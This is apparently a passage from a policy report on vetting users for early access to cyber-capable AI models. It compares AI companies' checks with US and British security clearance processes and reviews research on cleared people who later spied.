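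Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one detail, that the framework would exempt cheaper models that developers release openly. In September a coalition from the left and the right called for the framework to be published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the only companies that had read the rules were big ones. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell, among other things, which models it covers or who has access to it. It appears not to have been released since.

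Officials can draw up a list of approved users in days, and a developer can enforce it without assessing anyone itself. Unlike the sanctions lists that banks use, which name the people to refuse, it names those to accept. Leaving an organisation off therefore has the same effect as refusing it, and nobody has to give a reason. The quality of the list depends on the judgement of those who choose the names, which outsiders cannot examine in this case.

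### Who should write the criteria

An AI company knows its model best and can act fastest. In April 2026 nobody else could choose the first users of Mythos Preview. But no single company understands all the systems that run power grids, phone networks and banks, so an AI company choosing users is likely to overlook organisations that matter. It also sells to the firms it is choosing between, which could bias its choices.

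A government knows some things that companies don't, such as which firms a hostile state has influence over. It can also claim to act for the public, though that claim is weak when it acts in secret. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the export controls turned a voluntary framework into a licence in all but name, because every developer saw what had happened to Anthropic. It adds that, with no public rules, an administration could name its own party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the opposition. That example is hypothetical, but nothing in the executive order would prevent it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the order as creating an involuntary approval system.

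Anthropic and the Center for American Progress both accept that the government should have some power to restrict AI models. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted as this one did against Mythos. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

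A paper from Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute, instead proposes a public process modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. This custom replaced years of hostility between researchers and companies, and it worked because everybody knew the rules. The paper calls for equally visible rules on early access to cyber-capable models, covering who is eligible, how to apply, what participants must do in return, in what order access widens, who coordinates the process, and who sets the terms and penalties. Eligibility would depend on risk, with priority for organisations whose disruption would threaten national security, the economy or public safety.

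All four authors work for Comcast, a large American telecoms company that would have a good claim under that test. Their argument does not depend on where they work, but their employer's interest is a reason to let others help write the definition. The comparison with disclosure is also imperfect. A researcher who finds a flaw can usually tell the software's maker first, but a general model has no obvious first user, and people disagree about who it should be. Published rules would at least let a rejected organisation see which condition it had failed to meet, though they would not end that disagreement.

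Publishing the criteria for importance is unlikely to help attackers meet them, because no criminal can acquire 100 million dependent users in order to qualify. Lists of acceptable documents are easier to exploit, but Anthropic already publishes much of its own list. The government could publish its definition of a trusted partner and still keep secret how it tests models and what it knows about particular firms.

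*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the European Union's AI Act as evidence that this is practicable. The Act publicly sets out officials' powers to demand information about models and to evaluate them. Those powers cover officials' own access, not the choice of private users, so the example shows only that a government can examine sensitive models under public rules. RUSI recognises that formal standards take time, and suggests starting with a shared vocabulary and published criteria for what a trusted partner must do.

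### Large firms, concentrated power and the head start

Better rules would not satisfy critics who object to access tiers altogether. Their strongest argument is that tiers increasingly favour established firms over time. A test of importance selects large organisations by design. A security company that wins customers through early access becomes more important, which strengthens its claim to the next model. Smaller firms cannot catch up by doing good work, because they lack the tool that the work now requires. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that OpenAI's early group for GPT-5.5-Cyber overlapped heavily with Glasswing's. It expects firms to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of research, since staying in favour matters more than having the best product.

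The same process concentrates power over the AI companies. RUSI argues that a government can press a developer hardest when the two negotiate alone, with no common standard to appeal to, and that developers are reluctant to resist because official favour is commercially valuable. Countries outside the arrangement have reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones. The Stimson Center argues that restricting access takes up money and attention that should go into repairing systems. It notes that the administration was proposing to cut $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

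R Street also argues that restricting access makes no one safer. If a bank and an attacker have the same model, the bank can run it continuously on its own source code and permanently fix the flaws it finds, while the attacker has to work from outside. On this view, equal access favours the defender, and access tiers restrict only honest users, because attackers can turn to freely downloadable models.

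Ee and Kraprayoon reply that repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Developers have to test a repair before they release it, and the organisations that install it have to test it again. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. If everyone gets a powerful model on the same day, attackers can use the flaws it finds immediately, while defenders are still waiting for repairs. Giving the model to selected defenders first lets them fix some of the flaws before attackers can start. The bank in R Street's example also depends on a lot of software that it did not write and cannot repair, so its safety depends partly on how quickly its suppliers repair it.

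This is a good answer for keystone defenders. When Microsoft repairs Windows, a small hospital that installs the update benefits without needing access to the model itself. The answer is weaker for software that few others use, since no member of Glasswing will examine the hospital's home-made booking system. Ee and Kraprayoon acknowledge this drawback and others. Managed access delays useful products, makes developers' claims hard to check and divides organisations into those that have the technology and those that don't. They think the head start justifies these drawbacks only if governments use the time to help the organisations without access. They want public money for tools that a hospital or water company can run, and engineers to help install them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on automated repair tools for hospitals.

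Their argument also limits how long importance can justify a closed list. They estimate that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by about eight months. The Stimson Center, which concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, cites six to nine months. The head start that Glasswing's first members got from Mythos Preview in April would therefore run out around the end of 2026. Newer models create a new head start, but each time the developer has to show that defenders are still using the time to make repairs.

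## How security clearance decisions are made

The US government has not published how it chooses "trusted partners" for AI models, but anyone can read how it decides who may see classified information. An agency or contractor first sponsors the person. The person fills in a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers. An official then weighs the results against thirteen published guidelines and grants or refuses the clearance, a step called adjudication. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

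President Clinton set the basic rules in *Executive Order 12968* (1995), which later presidents have amended. The thirteen guidelines are in *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), a directive better known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued it as Security Executive Agent, the official in charge of clearance policy. The guidelines were still in force in 2026, and judges who hear contractors' cases continue to apply them, as Borgstrom (2026) did in March. When the government loosened its rules on medical marijuana that spring, the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) warned that clearance holders still could not use it. The rest of the clearance process has changed much more under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018.

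### Sponsorship and need

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor must put them forward, and usually does so only after offering them a job. Under Executive Order 12968, agencies may request a clearance only where there is a "demonstrated, foreseeable need for access". They must keep the number of cleared people to a minimum, request no higher level than the work requires, and end a person's access when it is no longer needed.

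Security clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak would do. A clearance makes someone eligible to see documents at that level, but whoever holds a document must also decide that the person needs it for their work. This second check is called need-to-know. AI companies have no equivalent because they approve the user, not each job.

Only US citizens can hold a full clearance. A foreigner with rare expertise may get limited access to a particular project, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's country, and only if investigators can properly check the person's previous ten years.

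### The questionnaire and the investigation

The standard questionnaire asks about homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drugs, arrests, mental health and misuse of computers. Many questions cover the past seven or ten years. A simpler form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, is slowly replacing this questionnaire and two others. Agencies collected just over 300 of the new forms between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the reform.

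People with access must also give investigators written consent to see their bank records, credit reports and foreign travel records. The consent lasts until three years after their access ends. Under the 1995 text, investigators could use it only on specific grounds, such as signs that the person was leaking secrets, had heavy debts or had become rich without explanation.

Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit, employment and education records. For the most sensitive jobs, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as neighbours, colleagues and former spouses. They ask these people to name others, so that the applicant does not choose every witness. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page lists separate directives on lie-detector tests and the use of public social media posts.

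The depth of the investigation depends on the job. The reform is replacing five tiers with three, for low-, moderate- and high-risk jobs. Between April and June 2026, a first investigation took 57 days on average for moderate-risk jobs, which include those needing a Secret clearance, and 82 days for high-risk ones. Agencies can let people start sooner by making a preliminary decision based on the most revealing records. These decisions took about 11 days for moderate-risk jobs and 24 for high-risk ones. Anthropic's checks are quicker largely because they involve none of this fieldwork.

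By mid-2026, 39 agencies used a service that adjudicates simple cases automatically. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most background investigations, is also trying to use AI for what one of its officials called "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human, according to *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

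### The thirteen guidelines

SEAD 4 pairs each guideline with a reason for concern.

| Guideline | Concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Someone who supports acts against the country may be unwilling to protect its secrets |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, contacts or business interests abroad may divide a person's loyalty or expose them to pressure |
| C. Foreign preference | Someone who favours another country may act in its interests |
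| D. Sexual behaviour | Criminal or reckless behaviour may show poor judgement or make blackmail possible |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty and rule-breaking, especially lying during vetting, suggest that a person is unreliable |
| F. Financial considerations | Debt may show poor self-control and create a motive to sell secrets; unexplained wealth may come from crime or spying |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Heavy drinking can impair judgement and self-control |
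| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Drugs can impair a person, and illegal use shows a willingness to break the law |
| I. Psychological conditions | Some conditions can impair judgement or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crime casts doubt on a person's willingness to follow rules |
| K. Handling protected information | Someone who has mishandled secrets, including a company's, may do so again |
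| L. Outside activities | Other work may conflict with the duty to protect secrets |
| M. Use of information technology | Someone who breaks the rules on computer systems may not protect sensitive ones |

Most of these guidelines concern carelessness or weaknesses that somebody else could exploit, and few concern an existing intent to betray the country. A loyal employee with gambling debts is a worry because a foreign intelligence officer might offer to pay off the debts. Among the five questions about an applicant, the guidelines cover both how likely the applicant is to misuse access and how well they can keep it from others.

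The directive also bars officials from holding mental health counselling or sexual orientation alone against someone, and from disqualifying an American for having a second citizenship without evidence of a conflict or concealment.

### Weighing a concern against its explanation

Under each guideline, SEAD 4 lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate a security concern. An adjudicator first asks whether the facts raise a concern, then whether anything mitigates it.

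When adjudicators assess foreign influence, for example, an applicant's brother in another country becomes a concern if contact with him creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or manipulation. That risk depends partly on whether his country is known to seek American secrets. The applicant can answer the concern by showing that the brother's job and location make a conflict of loyalties unlikely. Deep, long-standing ties to the United States also help if the adjudicator can expect the applicant to put American interests first.

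Financial problems call for a different kind of answer, because what the applicant did about them matters as much as how they arose. Unpaid debts may disqualify someone. Losing a job or falling ill can excuse the debts, but only if the person then acted responsibly, for example by calling creditors and keeping to a repayment plan. An applicant can also dispute a debt with supporting documents.

The guideline on information technology is the most relevant to security researchers, and it is strict. Any unauthorised entry into a computer system may disqualify a person, whatever the motive. There are four possible answers: 

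- the misuse happened long ago or in circumstances unlikely to recur; 
- it was minor and solely meant to help an organisation work efficiently; 
- it was accidental, and the person promptly tried to put it right and reported it; 
- it resulted from poor training or unclear instructions. 

None of these mentions good-faith security research. Someone who entered a stranger's system without permission to prove it was unsafe would probably have to rely on the passage of time. A judge can deny a clearance under this guideline alone, as happened to a contractor's employee in Borgstrom (2025), *ISCR Case No. 24-02486*.

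A law called the Bond Amendment bars current illegal drug users from any clearance, whatever their explanation, and agencies cannot waive the ban. People who have served at least a year in prison after a federal conviction need a special waiver to access the most sensitive material.

### Whole-person judgement and doubt

The adjudicator does not add up the concerns. Whole-person judgement means weighing everything known about someone, favourable and unfavourable, together. For any troubling conduct, SEAD 4 directs the adjudicator to consider nine factors:

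1. how serious and extensive it was
2. the circumstances, including whether the person knew what they were taking part in
3. how often it happened and how recently
4. the person's age and maturity at the time
5. whether they took part voluntarily
6. whether they have changed since
7. their motive
8. whether anyone could use it to put pressure on them
9. how likely it is to happen again.

The directive does not assign weights to any of these and describes the result as "an overall common sense judgment". Several small problems may together justify a refusal even if none would alone. Applicants to Anthropic and OpenAI face the same uncertainty, but a clearance applicant at least knows which facts could resolve each concern.

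If the adjudicator remains unsure, SEAD 4 requires that "any doubt" be "resolved in favor of the national security". An applicant who may well be trustworthy can therefore be denied a clearance. The rule makes sense for an employer that can usually find another candidate and could suffer great harm from a single spy. But it places the burden of uncertainty on honest applicants, some of whom lose their careers, and some cleared people have still become spies.

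If the applicant has only partly addressed a concern, the agency may also grant the clearance with conditions, such as extra monitoring, limits on access or regular financial statements. It can grant a waiver despite a serious problem if the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.

The guidelines bind officials but not the president. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported that President Trump has revoked clearances directly by executive order, including those of Joe Biden and Hillary Clinton.

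### One researcher with three problems

Suppose a defence contractor wants to hire a 31-year-old security researcher for work that needs a Secret clearance. At 19 she broke into her university's network out of curiosity, and nobody charged her. She now owes $30,000 in overdue medical bills. Her father, a retired teacher, lives in Portugal.

The break-in raises concerns under the guidelines on information technology and criminal conduct, the second of which covers offences that never led to a charge. In her favour, she was young, twelve years have passed, and since then she has tested systems only with their owners' permission. If she still probed strangers' websites without permission, the old offence would look like the start of a habit and its age would help her much less.

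Her debts raise a concern too, although the illness behind them was largely beyond her control. The adjudicator would ask what she did when the bills arrived. A year of payments under an agreed plan would count strongly in her favor.

Her father is a smaller problem because a foreign spy is unlikely to try to reach her through a retired teacher in a friendly country, even though she phones him regularly.

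The adjudicator must then consider the three together. A person who needs money and has family abroad is easier to pressure than someone with only one of these difficulties. Given her father's situation and a working repayment plan, she would probably get the clearance, perhaps on condition that she submits regular financial statements. If her father instead worked for a ministry in a country known to target Americans for secrets, the agency might well refuse her because the doubt would be greater, even though she had done nothing differently.

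Her honesty could matter more than any of this. Suppose she denies the break-in when an investigator asks about it, and a former classmate later describes it. The lie would be recent even though the offence is twelve years old, and under SEAD 4 an applicant who refuses to give truthful answers will normally be denied clearance. She could repair the damage by correcting her answer before anyone confronted her with the facts. Mitigating the original conduct is not always enough. In Harvey (2026), *ISCR Case No. 25-00531*, the judge found that an applicant had mitigated concerns about drugs and information technology, but not about personal conduct.

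### Continuous vetting

For decades, investigators re-examined clearance holders only every five or ten years. Someone could run up debts or get arrested soon after a review and, if nobody reported it, keep their access for years. DCSA stopped offering these periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions. It now relies on continuous vetting, meaning repeated automated checks of sources such as criminal, credit and travel records.

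A match produces an alert but does not automatically end the person's access. Staff first confirm that the alert concerns the right person and is serious enough to pursue. An adjudicator then weighs the new facts and whether the person reported them voluntarily, told the truth and sought help. Someone who reports their own arrest for drunk driving is in a better position than someone who waits for the alert.

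Automated checks cannot detect some things, such as a new friendship with a foreign official. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026) therefore requires contractors' cleared staff to submit a new questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Clearance holders must also report certain changes in their lives as they happen.

By June 2026, continuous vetting covered 78% of the workforce that the government intends to include, a group that extends well beyond clearance holders. The Performance Accountability Council nevertheless rated its progress on managing risk "poor" because improvements to the checks were late. The number of unfinished investigations at DCSA also rose from about 101,000 to 121,000 in one quarter, partly because investigators had to follow up on alerts from continuous vetting.

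Contractors have complained about how alerts are handled, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). About 948,000 of their employees are in the system. Executive Gov, a trade news site, reported that unresolved alerts had stopped some of them from moving to new jobs. DCSA has had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. A company that monitors AI users would face the same problem, since software can produce alerts much faster than people can resolve them.

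### Clearing a company

Under the National Industrial Security Program rule (32 CFR Part 117), a contractor needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before its staff can work with classified information. A company, like an individual, cannot sponsor itself. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must show that the company needs access for a particular piece of work.

The company must be organised under US law and have a record of obeying it. Its most senior manager, its security officer and the head of its insider threat programme all need personal clearances at the same level as the company's. Other directors and executives must either get clearances or formally give up access to classified material and influence over the classified work. The facility clearance does not cover the rest of the staff, so each employee who needs access must also go through the individual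 process. Anthropic and OpenAI leave the vetting of individual employees to the organisation.

The government also tests for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The question is whether a foreign interest could direct the company in a way that exposes secrets or disrupts classified work, even if it has never used that power. The company answers a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, which covers much more than shareholders. It asks about:

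- foreign holdings of 5% or more of any class of shares
- foreign citizens among the directors and executives
- foreign rights to appoint directors
- contracts with foreign parties and debts to them
- income, if one foreign source provides at least 5% of revenue or all foreign sources together provide at least 30%
- shares held in the names of intermediaries, which can hide the real owner.

An applicant who answers yes to one of these questions can still be cleared. Officials consider which country is involved, whether it spies on American companies, whether its government owns the investor, and how sensitive the work is. They then choose an agreement strong enough to contain the risk.

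If a foreign investor holds too few shares to appoint a director, the company may only need to pass a board resolution certifying that the investor will have no access to classified information. If the investor can appoint a director but does not control the company, a security control agreement requires the company to add at least one outside director to oversee security. Any such director must be an American who has a security clearance and is approved by the government.

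Stricter terms apply when a foreign parent company controls the business. Under a special security agreement, the parent has representatives on the board, but outside directors outnumber them, and the business may need special permission to work with the most sensitive material. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, the parent hands nearly all its voting rights to cleared Americans and keeps little more than the financial benefits of ownership.

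Suppose a French group buys an American firm that tests military networks. The firm can keep its classified work if the group accepts one of these agreements, and officials inspect whether the terms are being followed. The June 2026 order against foreign users of Anthropic's models allowed no such adjustment. The FOCI process is slower, but it lets officials accept foreign money while limiting foreign control.

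### British vetting

Britain also requires a sponsor and looks at similar weaknesses, but its levels depend on the type of threat as well as the secrecy of the information. A Counter-Terrorist Check is for people who work near likely targets of terrorism. A Security Check is for regular access to secret material and relies mainly on a questionnaire and on criminal, credit and security service records. Developed Vetting is for the most sensitive posts and adds enquiries among people who know the applicant and a long interview about the applicant's private life.

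The main difference for foreigners is that Britain does not generally require citizenship. It usually expects applicants to have lived in the country long enough for officials to check their past, typically five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. Many posts are still open only to British citizens.

### Powers that AI companies lack

An AI company could copy the thirteen guidelines, but it could not easily check whether an applicant met them. US investigators can search police, immigration and intelligence records that no private company can see. An AI company could ask applicants to agree to a credit check or a commercial background check, but these cover less and work poorly across borders. If someone has moved between several countries, their report may be clean only because it missed records held elsewhere.

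Interviews are easier for an AI company to imitate, since it can telephone a user's former employer. But the employer has no duty to answer, and may say little for fear of a lawsuit. Clearance investigators can also visit an applicant's neighbours and ask for the names of other people to interview. Doing the same for thousands of AI users around the world would take months and cost far more than most subscriptions bring in.

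Lying on a clearance form is a federal crime under section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code, punishable by up to five years in prison. The Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), the directive for contractors' cases, lists this section among its references. Someone who lies to an AI company risks a closed account and perhaps a lawsuit or a fraud case. Those risks would do little to deter an applicant abroad who is using someone else's passport.

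The clearance system also depends on an employer who sees the person at work. Managers may notice that someone has started drinking, has suddenly become rich or asks for files unrelated to their job, and Executive Order 12968 encourages colleagues to report such concerns. An AI company can get similar help from an honest firm when it approves that firm's security team, but it can observe an independent researcher only through their account. It can record every request the researcher makes to the model, in more detail than any manager could watch an employee, but it can't see the debts or threats that might lead an honest user to start misusing the model.

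## What clearance vetting has missed and how well it predicts betrayal

Clearance officials have far greater powers to check applicants than AI companies do, but people they approved have still sold secrets, leaked them and killed colleagues. Sometimes investigators left work unfinished or could not get information held by police, colleagues saw warning signs and kept quiet, or an employee became disloyal after years of good service. Better approval criteria would have prevented only some of these failures.

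### Investigations without a final review

From 1996 to 2014 a private contractor, US Investigations Services (USIS), carried out background investigations for the federal Office of Personnel Management. Its contract required it to review the quality of completed investigations. Blake Percival, a former USIS executive, sued the company under a law that lets private citizens bring fraud claims on the government's behalf. The government joined the case and alleged that USIS had deliberately skipped these reviews from March 2008 to September 2012 to increase its revenue, according to SC Magazine. The Washington Times (2014) put the number of unreviewed investigations at about 650,000, or 40% of the company's workload. USIS officials called the practice "dumping". Meanwhile the agency paid the company $11.7 million in performance awards.

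USIS and its parent company settled in 2015 by giving up at least $30 million that they said the agency owed them, the Justice Department announced. They admitted no guilt, according to Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015). The allegations never went to trial, and a file that nobody reviewed may still be accurate. But an adjudicator can weigh only what is in the file, and according to the government, the agency was paying bonuses to a company that submitted incomplete files. Anthropic and OpenAI, which leave identity checks to Persona, could guard against the same failure by rechecking a random sample of Persona's decisions themselves.

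### Police records that investigators could not get

In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, who worked for a defence contractor, shot dead 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had held a Secret clearance since 2008 and used it to get into the base. According to The Washington Times (2014), he received the clearance despite earlier arrests for violent incidents involving guns. He also had a history of misconduct in the Navy, and in the month before the shooting he went to veterans' hospitals complaining of insomnia and other problems.

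One of the arrests was in Seattle. Federal law requires local police to give criminal histories to clearance investigators, but it is vague about what they must share. The House Oversight Committee's *Slipping Through the Cracks* (2014) found that 450 police departments did not cooperate with investigators, including those of Seattle, New York and Washington, D.C.

A Pentagon review found that stricter vetting could have prevented the shooting, according to Time's *Navy Yard Shooting Review Recommends Security Clearance Reforms*, though that is easier to conclude in hindsight. A full police report would have raised a concern about criminal conduct, but an adjudicator in 2008 might still have decided that an old arrest no longer mattered. Adjudicators also use the guidelines to judge whether someone will protect secrets, but Alexis used his clearance to enter the site.

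### Colleagues who kept quiet

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret information about the war in Ukraine and other subjects with a group on Discord, a chat platform. Federal agents arrested him in April 2023, and he later pleaded guilty. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*, the Air Force's inspector general found that some people in his unit knew of up to four times he had behaved questionably, and that a smaller group knew more about how he was seeking out intelligence.

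Three of them knew they had a duty to report him and deliberately did not, Task & Purpose reported. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, ranging in rank from staff sergeant to colonel. The inspector general found no evidence that Teixeira's superiors knew he was passing the information on, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). They had seen him looking at material he had no reason to read, which is often the only visible sign before a leak. Automated checks of credit and criminal records would not have detected this.

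Colleagues have stayed silent in spy cases too. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) found that reports from co-workers led to the capture of some spies, while reluctance to report let others continue. It also describes Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin who told his supervisors in the early 1980s that he was in distress and wanted them to take away his clearance. Because he would have been hard to replace, they sent him for counselling and left his access in place. He passed secrets to East Germany for years.

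### Betrayal after years of service

Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for about two decades when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he spied for nearly nine years before his arrest. He wanted $50,000 to pay off debts, although he later told an interviewer that the money mattered because it showed he was not a failure. The guideline on finances describes his problem well, but no check made when he was hired could have found debts he had not yet run up.

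Herbig and Wiskoff counted at least six Americans who were already spying when officials rechecked them and let them keep their clearances. They write that vetting "is not designed to identify ongoing espionage". It has still exposed at least one spy, a CIA officer named Harold Nicholson, who started selling secrets to Russia in June 1994 and did not pass a routine lie-detector test in October 1995. That led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and the FBI arrested him 13 months after the test. One success is weak evidence that lie-detector tests work, and the US National Research Council has calculated that they would flag a great many innocent people for each spy.

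Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, gave journalists thousands of classified documents in 2013. USIS had vetted him, but Raymond reported in *Firm That Vetted Snowden In $30 Million Settlement With U.S.* that the lawsuit over skipped reviews was separate from questions about his case. Even a thorough check might have missed him. Someone who decides that the public should know a secret may have none of the weaknesses the guidelines look for, and may decide only after being vetted.

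### What the Defense Department knows about Americans who spied

In 1985 the authorities arrested 11 Americans for espionage, a record at the time. The Stilwell Commission, which investigated security practices that year, said the rules for refusing clearances needed "a firmer basis in research". It wanted evidence that the grounds for refusal, such as heavy drinking, made someone more likely to betray secrets, according to the background article *Espionage*. The Defense Department set up a research centre, PERSEREC, in 1986.

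PERSEREC has since collected the known cases. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 people. Most had been convicted of espionage or a related crime. The rest had defected, died or made a deal with prosecutors, or had escaped conviction for some other reason despite clear evidence against them. The details come mainly from newspapers, books and court papers.

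Of the 209, 186 committed what Herbig calls classic espionage, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government. When they began, 134 of the 186 (72%) held a clearance. Another 20 used an accomplice's access, and 10 relied on clearances they no longer held, for instance by selling what they remembered. Vetting had approved most of these spies at some point, but it has covered a smaller share of offenders in recent decades. Among everyone in the study who began after 1989, including people who broke export laws or acted as foreign agents, 43% had no clearance at the start.

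Money was the main or only motive for 63% of spies who began in the 1980s, but for only 37% of those who began later. Loyalty to another country or cause rose from 18% to 35%. Disgruntlement, usually with an employer, came third in the later group at 15%. Heuer wrote in *The Insider Espionage Threat* that about 75% of cleared spies over two decades had volunteered or been brought in by a friend who had. Employees therefore go looking for a buyer more often than a foreign officer finds an indebted employee and offers help.

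Herbig and Wiskoff conclude that very few people apply for a clearance intending to spy, though they give no number. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney (2014) also thinks it is more common for a trusted employee to end up in circumstances that make spying attractive. Two exceptions, Ana Montes and Walter Kendall Myers, did great damage. Montes went to Cuba for intelligence training in 1985, then became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, and spied until her arrest in 2001. Cuban intelligence told Myers to find a job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department, gained a Secret clearance and later a Top Secret one, and spied for decades.

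An AI company should be cautious about assuming that its applicants are equally innocent when they apply. Spying from inside the government requires getting a job, waiting for months and building a career, whereas someone who wants an AI model for a single break-in can apply and expect an answer within days. Some vetted security professionals have turned to cybercrime after years of honest work, but among people who misuse a model, the share who planned to before applying could be much higher than among government spies.

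### The evidence on each guideline

Herbig and Wiskoff checked the 150 spies known by 2001 against the thirteen clearance guidelines and found that 80% had done something, or been in a situation, that the guidelines treat as a concern.

| What the sources reported | Guideline | Share of the 150 spies |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives, close contacts or business ties abroad | Foreign influence | 44% |
| Debts that made them willing to sell secrets | Financial considerations | 39% |
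| Illegal drug use | Drug involvement | 27% |
| Heavy drinking | Alcohol consumption | 27% |
| Allegiance to another country or cause | Allegiance | 20% |
| Spending beyond their known income | Financial considerations | 18% |
| Gambling | Financial considerations | 9% |
| Crimes against people or property | Criminal conduct | 7% |

These figures can't show how well the guidelines predict spying, because they lack a comparison with honest clearance holders. If 39% of all cleared people had serious debts, knowing about debt would not help an adjudicator predict who will spy. If only 10% did, debt would be about four times as common among spies and worth taking seriously. Herbig and Wiskoff say they could not determine how the spies differed from other cleared people, and that these concerns "cannot by themselves predict espionage". Neither of the two PERSEREC reports estimates how much more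 likely someone is to spy if they have debts or any other problem covered by the guidelines.

The case for looking at finances is still fairly good, because debts explain the crime in many cases and the later report found debt trouble in 33% of its larger group. Half of the 84 spies who acted mainly for money bought things they did not seem able to afford, including houses and cars. Noticing such spending helps catch a spy who is already being paid, but it cannot help an official decide whom to approve.

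Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies but 3.8% of the US population in 2000. Foreign intelligence services had recruited about two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments, compared with 6% of those without. This fits the guideline's reasoning that foreign governments make use of such ties. But the comparison with the US population is rough. The spies should be compared with cleared workers over the same five decades, and agencies may employ more naturalised citizens than average in jobs that need foreign languages. A rule against naturalised citizens would also have missed the 83% of spies who were born American.

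The figure for allegiance is partly circular, because researchers often learned where a spy's loyalties lay from the spying. Montes and Myers had good reason to hide their loyalties from investigators.

Criminal records are also hard to interpret. John Walker, who sold Navy codes to the Soviet Union for 17 years, had been convicted of burglary as a teenager. Roderick Ramsay robbed a bank the year he joined the Army, and later sold NATO's plans for defending Europe. But only 7% of the spies had a reported history of such crimes, which could mean either that crime predicts espionage poorly or that vetting had already kept out most people with serious records.

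Recent cases give little support to the fear of blackmail, which underlies much of the guideline on sexual behaviour and part of several others. Coercion was the main or only motive for five of the 150 spies, and the latest of those cases dates from 1978. Among spies who began after 1979, Herbig's later study found none whose main or only motive was coercion, though it was a lesser motive for four. Here too, vetting may have kept out the people easiest to blackmail.

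The list has no entry for misuse of computer systems, the guideline that matters most to security researchers. However, Herbig (2017) describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that compared spies with employees who had sabotaged their employers' computers. In both groups, troubling behaviour was often visible beforehand, and many organisations had missed or ignored rule-breaking. This is a reason to act on rule-breaking at work, but it does not show that someone who once entered a network out of curiosity will later betray an employer, because the study compared only wrongdoers.

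### Why these studies cannot measure accuracy

To measure how accurate vetting is, a researcher would need to know how many of the people approved stayed honest, how many betrayed the trust placed in them, and how many of the people refused would have done each. PERSEREC's database contains only offenders, so it can show how vetting failed but not how often it was right.

Nobody can observe how refused applicants would have behaved in the job, because they had no access to secrets they could betray. A refused applicant who never commits a crime may have been wrongly refused or may have lacked the opportunity.

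Known spies are also very few. In 1985, when the number of Americans known to be spying or trying to spy peaked at 35, about 4.3 million people held Defense Department clearances. Even if all 35 had held one, they would have been about one in 120,000 clearance holders. With so few cases, one spy ring can change the percentages. Seven of the 150 spies belonged to Clyde Conrad's ring in Germany, where Ramsay paid two of his recruits largely in marijuana and hashish.

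The data leave out undetected spies and those whose cases remain secret, which affects even the most encouraging trend. Among people who began spying before 1980, 37% spied for at least five years. The share fell to 26% for those who began in the 1980s and 18% for those who began later. Herbig calls this heartening for spy catchers. Part of the fall may be real, but a spy who began in 2008 and was still undetected in 2015 could not appear in the figures, while one who began in 1975 had 40 years to be found. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Montes, began working for Cuba in 1983, and the public did not learn of it until 2013.

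Public sources distort the picture further, because reporters describe a famous spy's drinking and debts in detail but write only a few lines about an obscure one. When sources did not mention a problem, Herbig and Wiskoff had to group the person with those who did not have it, so their figures probably understate how common the problems were. They also found that 27% of the spies had been through a divorce, bereavement, move or similar upheaval shortly before they began spying. This would be a useful warning sign only if such upheaval were less common among honest people, and Herbig and Wiskoff observe that most people face unexpected ups and downs within any eight months.

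PERSEREC later widened its research to include all publicly known cases in which people deliberately took Defense Department resources without permission (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019). The additional cases make patterns easier to see, but the research still leaves out people who were never caught.

### Honest people refused, delayed or frightened

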